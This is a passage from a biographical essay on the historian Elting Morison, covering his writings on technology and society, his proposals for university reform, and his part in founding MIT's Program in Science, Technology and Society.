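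This gap does more damage than it would in most biographies because the book is about inherited values. Stimson got his prejudices from the same world as his sense of duty, and they affected how he used his power. In Nicaragua in 1927 he took to Anastasio Somoza, the future dictator, who had good manners and fluent English, and dismissed the rebel Augusto Sandino as a bandit. Hodgson suspected class feeling in that judgement. Morison has some excuse, since the idea of an American "establishment", which later writers used to examine men like Stimson as a group, barely existed in the United States in 1960. But he had also written his long biography of Admiral Sims with the help of people who had an interest in the subject's good name, and there he had been franker about his subject's faults.

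The Society of American Historians gave the book its Francis Parkman Prize.

### The university as a check on technology

In the early 1960s Morison began to argue publicly for changes his committee had proposed for MIT alone. Goodbody quotes him in September 1963 as saying that universities could bring people and technology into step, but that "they must first reorganize themselves by allowing artists and scientists to mingle."

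He made the case at more length in 1964, in the first Lemann lecture at Harvard, part of a series called "Can We Design the Future?" According to The Harvard Crimson's *Social Sciences Hold Key to Control Of Technology, M.I.T. Professor Says*, he compared modern technology to a Frankenstein that threatened to destroy its maker. He thought people could control it through education, and he expected the university to influence the culture more than any other institution. He complained that universities had so far been too busy extending technical knowledge to worry about what it was for. He wanted them to spend at least as much time and money on the social sciences as on the physical sciences.

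Two of his proposals would have been familiar to readers of the Lewis report. He argued that universities should give more weight to the humanities, because people could control technology only if they understood what a human being is as clearly as they understood what a machine is. He also wanted universities to reduce specialisation, especially for undergraduates, and to bring the sciences and the humanities closer together. He described the modern "multi-university" as a collection of "bits and pieces."

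A university that relies on sponsors for most of its research, as MIT did, is a doubtful check on the technology those sponsors want. Morison was well placed to see this problem, but his argument leaves it unresolved, since better philosophy courses would not change who funds the laboratories. He was also asking universities to reform themselves, although in 1950 he had doubted that any society could do so. He named no outsider who might force them to change, as Roosevelt had forced the navy.

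Morison also tried to change education before university. During the 1960s he chaired the social science committee of Educational Services, Inc., which was redesigning the social studies curriculum for American primary and secondary schools.

### *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*

The MIT Press published Morison's essays on technology as *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* in 1966. The book reprints the gunnery study and adds other cases, including a fast naval steamship of the 1860s and the Bessemer process, as well as chapters on card files and computers. According to a description of the paperback (Morison, 1968), the book is about the nature of technological change, the "fission" this change causes in society, and how society reacts.

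In the gunnery study, the machine is plainly an improvement and the trouble comes from the people who refuse it. By the last chapter, Morison has largely reversed the problem. He suggests that the technological system may have grown so large and intricate, and may be changing so fast, that people find it increasingly hard to live "comfortably and fully within it." He adds that human beings have at last gained considerable control over nature, but may find that in doing so they have made "an artificial environment of such complication that we cannot control it."

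These are different fears, though he offers them as two ways of saying the same thing. A system could be well controlled and still be miserable to live in, or it could be comfortable for years and then fail in a way that nobody had foreseen. In the Harvard lecture, with its monster, Morison was more concerned with loss of control. In 1985 he was more worried about the wrong kind of comfort. He told Invention & Technology that if people built everything around technical convenience, they might produce a "programmed environment" and live in it like drones, without the energy to change the machinery. He also mentioned a fragile technical structure that might break down and do great damage, so he never entirely gave up his fear of losing control.

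The computer sharpened both worries. In the spring of 1961 Morison's own school sponsored a lecture series for MIT's centenary, which Greenberger (1962) published as *Computers and the world of the future*. Jay Forrester, who designed the magnetic memory that computers of the period relied on, had moved to the same school and was building computer models of firms and later of whole societies. Morison's fullest comments on this work date from 1985, so they may not reflect what he thought in the 1960s. He regarded the models as "instruments of learning", still imprecise, that might in time help people think more clearly about how to organise a society. But he was uneasy that, while a visitor to the Chicago World's Fair of the 1890s could look at a steam engine and understand what it was doing, it was very hard to know what was going on inside a computer.

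His answer to the larger problem was to ask what people need and can stand before deciding what to build. In the same interview he suggested that experiments of some kind might supply the answers. This is more practical than the 1950 advice to identify with the process of adapting, because one can at least imagine carrying it out. He mentioned Volvo's smaller plants in Sweden, where the company had found that small groups worked better with machines than a large assembly line did. But a factory has an owner who can order the experiment and judge the result, and Morison did not explain who would do either for a society whose members want different things.

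The Academy of Management gave the book its McKinsey Award, which suggests that managers and those who taught them found a historian's essays useful. Dale Riepe reviewed it in 1967 for the historians of technology's journal, *Technology and Culture*, together with two books on society and human values, according to the bibliography that accompanies the memorial essays by Marx and colleagues. The publisher's summary of the fiftieth-anniversary edition, *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (Morison, 2016), mentions the three stages of resistance and the absent horses, both from the 1950 article, so this early case has evidently lasted better than the later warning.

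### Yale and the special laboratories

Morison had left MIT by the time the book appeared. Goodbody dates his move to Yale to 1965, and in 1966 he became professor of history and American studies and master of Timothy Dwight College, one of the university's residential colleges. He also directed the Scholars of the House programme. At Yale he argued that the humanities and the sciences should be taught together. As master he ran the kind of place his committee had wanted for MIT in 1949, where students could learn from the people they lived with. In 1966 he also became a trustee of Hampshire College, a new college in Massachusetts that had not yet opened.

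MIT continued to consult him. In 1969 he returned to the theme of his book when he spoke to its Commission on MIT Education. He said that people were no longer in the position of Job, struggling with an almighty God outside themselves. They had acquired that power, and now "we have to manage the plant."

That same year he served on the Pounds panel, which reviewed MIT's special laboratories during protests against military research on campus. Goodbody's entry records his membership but not what he argued. The best clue to his view is his committee's warning about secret research twenty years earlier, though Project Troy suggests he would not have wanted an absolute ban.

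## Planning MIT's program in Science, Technology and Society, 1972–1995

While Morison was at Yale, two MIT administrators, Jerome Wiesner and Walter Rosenblith, began planning a new kind of education for engineers. Wiesner, who had served with Morison on the staff committee of 1949 and on Project Troy, became MIT's president in 1971, with Rosenblith as provost. In the memorial essays he wrote with colleagues, Leo Marx recalled that they had started talking about the idea before they took office. They wanted students to leave MIT as technically competent as ever, but with a good grasp of history and of the society around them. Wiesner liked to call this a "curriculum for the twenty-first century."

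Morison half-jokingly called the planned program "the New Jerusalem," since prominent people at MIT had hoped for something like it for decades. According to Marx, the author of *The Machine in the Garden*, Wiesner and Rosenblith knew that Morison should lead the work, and were dismayed because MIT had only recently let him go after some twenty years. Marx admitted that this account was only "almost true." Morison returned in 1972 as Killian Professor and took charge of the planning. By about 1973 he was recruiting faculty, which is how he met Marx.

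Other universities had started similar programs earlier. Cutcliffe (2001), in *The Historical Emergence of STS as an Academic Field*, traces the first major American effort to Harvard, which began a Program on Technology and Society in 1964 with five million dollars from IBM. Harvard's program produced its final report in 1972, the year Morison returned to MIT, and Cutcliffe attributes its early end mainly to bureaucratic infighting. Cornell began offering undergraduate courses in 1969, partly in response to campus unrest. Many of the first courses elsewhere appeared at universities with engineering schools, where they could look like a superficial cultural addition to a technical education, but Wiesner and Rosenblith had more ambitious plans for MIT.

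### A college that became a program

They wanted a separate college, outside MIT's five existing schools, to study how technology and society change together. In 1975 they invited Kenneth Keniston, a Yale psychologist known for studying alienated and radical students, to help lead it. MIT News' *Remembering Kenneth Keniston* describes his appointment and Marx's as the first steps towards the college. Few of their new colleagues shared this vision. Many engineers and scientists doubted that it was a good use of MIT's resources, and some humanists who liked the goal had their own ideas about how to reach it and who should be in charge. Keniston and Marx later admitted that they sometimes felt they had walked into a "lion's den."

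Joel Moses, the provost in 1995, said more simply that the college failed because it did not attract enough money. He thought it would probably have failed anyway, because an exclusive college did not suit MIT's character and Wiesner's projects as president almost always conflicted with the power of the departments. The two explanations are compatible, since a president has trouble raising money for a college that his faculty does not want. The idea persisted, and in 1986 a committee under Marx proposed a College of the New Liberal Arts, in which students would master both a technical subject and one in the humanities, arts or social sciences. According to Segal's *MIT Issues Self-Examinations; Reports Support Diverse Reform*, Marx said he would be surprised if MIT ever adopted the plan.

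Morison retired in 1975, and MIT dates the founding of the Program in Science, Technology and Society to 1976. The program was part of the School of Humanities and Social Science, an arrangement its planners had hoped to avoid. MIT's *Science, Technology, and Society (STS)* dates the undergraduate program to 1980 and the doctoral program to 1988. According to Keniston's tribute, MIT had scaled back the planned college to a program "by the late 1970s," so it was probably still arguing about the new unit's form after the official founding.

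### Who founded it

MIT has called both Morison and Keniston founders of the program. Its obituary of Morison calls him "a founder" and, more precisely, credits him with a major role in conceiving and planning the program. MIT News' *Humanities to have Morison Professorship* uses nearly the same words. Marx called him the program's "founding spirit and intellectual guide." The 2020 tribute to Keniston calls Keniston the founder in its headline but "a founder and pillar" in the text, and does not mention Morison. There is no sign of a quarrel behind the omission, and Keniston himself organised the 1995 symposium in Morison's memory.

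Wiesner and Rosenblith had the original idea for the program, and Morison planned it and recruited for it from 1972. Keniston and Marx had to make it work among sceptical colleagues. It was insecure for years, as the faculty fought over tenure cases and, during the 1980s, MIT's leaders threatened to close it. Keniston became director in 1986, and one colleague remembered him as "saving STS at its most desperate moment." He believed that MIT would respect the program only if it had a first-rate graduate school, and he persuaded his colleagues to teach the social study of science and technology there as well as their history. MIT paid for one student, and Keniston and others raised the money for more.

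Invention & Technology credits the historian Merritt Roe Smith and his colleagues Loren Graham and Peter Buck with launching the doctoral program, so even that was not Keniston's work alone. Keniston saved the Science, Technology and Society program, but it might never have existed without Morison's planning. Both men can fairly be called founders of the program, but neither was its sole founder.

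There is less evidence of Morison's part in planning the program than these tributes suggest. Most of it comes from people who were honouring him, and apart from the recruiting they name no decision of his. The tributes also tend to overstate his record. MIT News, reporting on the 1995 symposium, wrote that he had helped establish both the program and the School of Humanities and Social Science, but in 1949 he had signed only the staff committee's findings, not the detailed case for more humanities teaching. MIT has also credited him with 35 years on its faculty. His two periods there total little more than twenty, so the figure must include part of his retirement, when he was still active at the institute.

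### *From Know-How to Nowhere*

Morison's last book, *From know-how to nowhere* (Morison, 1974), came out in November 1974, in the middle of the planning. It divides the history of American technology into two parts, "The Rule of Thumb" and "Ideas Come to Power." The heroes of the first part are John Jervis, who built canals, and John Fritz, who devised a mill for rolling iron rails between three rollers instead of two. Both worked with very little textbook knowledge. The main case in the second part is the tungsten filament of the electric lamp, which depended on laboratory research.

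He placed a chapter on the "reservoirs of knowledge" between the two, and he explained the image in his 1985 interview with Invention & Technology. From about 1870, British scholars worried that engineers were drawing off general ideas faster than anybody was replacing them. The Germans responded most systematically, and by the 1890s one German chemical company employed 148 scientific chemists. American steelmakers saw no need for research because they could meet rising demand by lighting another furnace. But nobody could use electricity well without a good deal of theory. Around the turn of the century, General Electric set up what Morison considered the first industrial laboratory to do serious basic research, and it was well ahead of most universities.

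As Kirkus Reviews summarises *From Know-How to Nowhere*, Morison argued that early American technology had limited aims and met distinct human needs, but that a general faith in progress had since taken over and nobody had stopped to decide what the changes were for. He saw a "mismatch" between people's power and their confusion about what they needed. He wanted them to find out what place work has in human nature, how much abstraction and logic people can stand, and how much power they can hold before they abuse it. He also proposed "committees of public safety," formed as needed, to coordinate research and engineering. This proposal went further than his 1964 Harvard lecture, which had left the whole task to universities, but the committees would have needed authority over company and military laboratories.

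The contrast between a purposeful past and an aimless present owes something to his choice of cases. A canal or railway company knows what it has to build. Steamboats fit the contrast less well, because Americans of Jervis's time spread them across the country before working out how to manage their dangers. In *Modern Technology* (Baker, Brooks and colleagues, 1980), a special issue of *Daedalus*, N. Bruce Hannay and Robert McGinn cite a federal estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,563 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress didn't pass its first law on steamboat explosions until 1838, and had to strengthen it in 1852.

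In the same issue, Morison's elder brother Robert, a physician who also taught at MIT, called the book a "deceptive little book" that purported to be everyman's history of engineering. It opens with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's call for a new vision of the world and closes with "Some Notes on Visions." Robert thought its main point was that nobody can sensibly assess a technology by adding up its short-term costs and benefits without some larger idea of the future it belongs to. He wrote that engineers could get a passenger to Paris in three hours but were very poor at saying what to do there.

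He had also used the book as one of the texts in a course. He spent most of his time explaining to the students that a different vision was even possible, but "scarcely one drooping eyelid was raised." One class is weak evidence, but the new field was supposed to reach students like these.

Six journals reviewed the book between December 1975 and October 1976, including journals for business historians and economists. Edwin Layton, a historian of the engineering profession, wrote the last of these reviews, in *Technology and Culture*.

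### Marx on means and ends

Marx thought the book's dominant question was, in Morison's words, "how to organize a technological world we can live in." He saw in it an old Puritan distinction between means and ends. New England Calvinists had honoured practical work as the way to a good life but valued spiritual purposes more highly. Marx thought Morison, whose grandfather was a clergyman and whose great-uncle built bridges, had inherited both attitudes. Morison loved the details of machines and thought them vitally important, but would not let technical power become a goal in itself. Marx credited Wisconsin with Morison's plain, gruff manner, which made him feel at home with engineers.

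This is convincing as a description of what Morison believed. It fits his 1974 book and his earlier complaint that universities had extended technical knowledge without asking what it was for. The family explanation is harder to accept, because other people came to the same concern without a New England ancestry. Rosenblith, who was born in Vienna, wanted much the same education for engineers, and Marx himself placed Morison among contemporaries, including Lewis Mumford and Karl Polanyi, who also believed that scholars had neglected technology. Morison's ancestry may still account for his tone and his taste for the Old Testament.

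Marx first described Morison's goal as a more humane and more just form of life, then admitted that these were his own words and that Morison's aim was more modest. The difference matters because people who disagree bitterly about justice can still agree that a factory is a miserable place to work.

### Whose purposes, and the claims of art

In April 1979 *Daedalus* brought sixteen people together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss technology. They included Rosenblith, both Morison brothers, and Alfred Chandler, once Elting Morison's assistant editor on the Roosevelt letters. According to the transcript that opens the volume by Baker and colleagues, Elting Morison kept returning to the question of purpose, arguing that managers, politicians and markets could not steer technology until people agreed more widely on what they wanted it to do. He was unhappy that technology had come to be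 seen as a problem, since he thought it offered more interesting opportunities than ever before.

Harvey Brooks, a Harvard specialist in technology policy, doubted that older value systems could help, because they had held particular groups together and often set them against others. Morison added that these systems had often taught people to accept what they could not change, while the modern problem was choosing among all the things they could do. Brooks also warned that stopping a technology can be as harmful as promoting it. He said that when the government banned phosphates, manufacturers switched to substitutes that poisoned children.

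Stephen Graubard, the editor, then asked who "we" referred to. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, pressed the point. He said that perhaps a hundred people in a few laboratories were working on things that could do enormous harm, and asked what ordinary people had done to deserve the results. Morison, playing on a famous Puritan sermon, replied that everyone was in the same predicament, "ignorant in the hands of an angry machine." This did not answer Weizenbaum, because everyone may face the same danger while only a few have any power over it. Wide agreement about purposes would not restrain those hundred researchers unless somebody could enforce it.

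Morison's own essay in the issue, "The Uncertain Relation," takes its title from an 1876 article by Alexander Holley, a steel engineer he admired. Morison adopted Holley's rule of design that a whole person must be able to fit and act comfortably within the machinery. He then cited four people who thought the fit had gone wrong. The physician George Beard had blamed steam engines, pocket watches and the telegraph for American nervousness a hundred years before. In 1901 Henry Adams had expected society to "break its damn neck," and Mumford and Whitehead had given similar warnings since. Morison concluded that people must either build a new culture strong enough to control their machines or watch society disintegrate. He considered pollution and the energy shortage "tertiary matters" by comparison.

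The predictions Morison cited prove less than he wanted. If observers have predicted collapse for a century and it has not come, one could equally conclude that societies adapt better than their critics expect. The rule he took from Holley is sounder and does not depend on a catastrophe.

In the essay, Morison looked to art for knowledge of human needs. In 1964 he had wanted universities to spend as much on the social sciences as on the physical sciences. Now he wrote that the social sciences and humanities scholarship had not supplied the necessary information, and that art was a better counterweight to science and engineering. Art deals with particular cases, so it preserves individual experiences that statistics leave out. It also works at the scale of the human senses, so it can help people judge when a machine has become too large or too fast for them. And because an artist has to decide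 what matters in an event, a work of art conveys values as well as facts.

Morison expected readers to find these claims "considerably inflated," and conceded that art had become specialised and had lost ground to science. He offered no example of a work of art that had changed the design of a machine. A novel may convince an engineer that an assembly line is unbearable, but he will not learn from it how far to slow the line down, and another novel may celebrate the line. The argument makes more sense as a defence of Morison's method. He had always preferred to study a single case, and managers had learned more from his study of one gun than from most general theories of change.

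### Second thoughts about educating engineers

In 1982 Morison wrote that MIT was "not yet a modern university," though he added that nowhere else was either. He said it had created new fields and strengthened old ones but, despite determined efforts, had not shown how they depended on one another. James Killian printed the statement in his memoirs, from which Thomas Hughes quoted it at the 1995 symposium. Ten years had passed since Morison returned to plan the undergraduate program in STS, but the program was only two years old, too new to have transformed anything. According to Hughes, Morison was especially worried that the humanities had too little to do with the rest of MIT. He thought humanists could work closely with engineers without losing their integrity, but he did not want them to imitate scientists.

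By 1985 he had come to doubt the original plan. He told Invention & Technology that he had taken part in efforts both to broaden engineers and to interest liberal arts students in technology, and that neither would succeed on its own. He thought engineers' strength was their urge to make things, and that too much teaching about social consequences would only complicate their lives. Liberal arts students, he said, were extraordinarily hard to interest in technical processes, as his brother had found. He advised young engineers to find a fellow student in history or philosophy, choose a problem that mattered to them both, and try to solve it together.

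This was quite different from Wiesner and Rosenblith's aim of giving each engineer both kinds of knowledge. It was closer to Project Troy, where specialists had educated one another by working on the same problem. Morison suggested the kidney dialysis machine as a subject for a class. Students could ask who should pay for it, whether engineers could make it more cheaply, which patients should have it first, and whether it sometimes prolonged life too far.

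The method is hard to use with undergraduates because two of them may have little to teach each other, unlike Troy's members, who were established scholars. Moses preferred to have one student learn both fields. In 1995 he proposed degrees such as "Mechanical Engineering with History," with about nine subjects in each field, and he thought departments would accept them because nobody would have to give up any power. The idea had come from a committee that Keniston chaired.

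Morison worked for the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation on its New Liberal Arts Program, which tried to bring technology and applied mathematics into colleges that taught little of either. Cutcliffe credits the program with an extensive series of books, monographs and course outlines. At the dinner after the 1995 symposium, Arthur Singer, a retired vice president of the foundation, praised Morison's "uncanny institutional savvy" and said he had also helped for many years with the foundation's plan to commission popular histories of twentieth-century technology.

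Morison thought popular instruction could easily go wrong. He had recently shocked admirers of EPCOT, the Disney park in Florida, by writing that he was not much impressed with it. He thought it was a first-rate amusement park but failed as a lesson in technology. He granted that computers had made the designers' task hard because onlookers cannot see how they work, but he thought the rides distracted visitors from how people make things. He had more hope of learning from Jay Forrester's models of society.

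Morison's standard was still what human beings need. He would rather people first decided what sort of life they wanted and then built machines to support it than built a machine to reach the moon and then looked for reasons to colonise it. He mentioned a factory where 180 people ran a process that 500 or 600 found difficult to manage elsewhere, though he doubted that people could reorganise the economy into smaller units simply by deciding to. He also now found "vision", a word from his last book, too strong, because he did not think people could imagine the right world for the whole human race.

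### Honours

Morison was a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which publishes *Daedalus*, for most of his career. The academy's *Elting Elmore Morison* records that he was elected as a historian in 1954, the year the last of the Roosevelt letters were published and well before his books on technology.

Morison died in Peterborough on 20 April 1995. At the symposium that December, Philip Khoury, the dean of humanities and social science, announced an Elting Morison Professorship. MIT established the chair in 1997, and its first holder was John Dower, a historian of Japan who won a Pulitzer Prize in 2000.

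In the same year, the Morison family and the Hitchiner Manufacturing Company, a foundry that his brother John had started, gave MIT $500,000 for an annual lecture and a $10,000 prize. Merton Flemings, an MIT metallurgist who had worked on the foundry's problems with his students, said in 1995 that no humanist other than Elting had "taken such an interest in metal rods." MIT News' *Morison Lecture and Prize in Science, Technology and Society* (2000) explains that the prize is for people who combine humanistic values with effectiveness in practical affairs. It honours Elting, the rest of his family and the company's engineers, and the family and the schools of engineering and humanities choose the winner together. Later recipients include the sociologist Alondra Nelson in 2020 and danah boyd in 2023, who lectured on how political forces shape American census data.

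The MIT Press reissued *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* in 2016, fifty years after it first appeared, with a foreword by Rosalind Williams, a historian of technology at MIT. The bibliography published with the essays by Marx and colleagues also lists Leo Marx as a contributor to the new edition.
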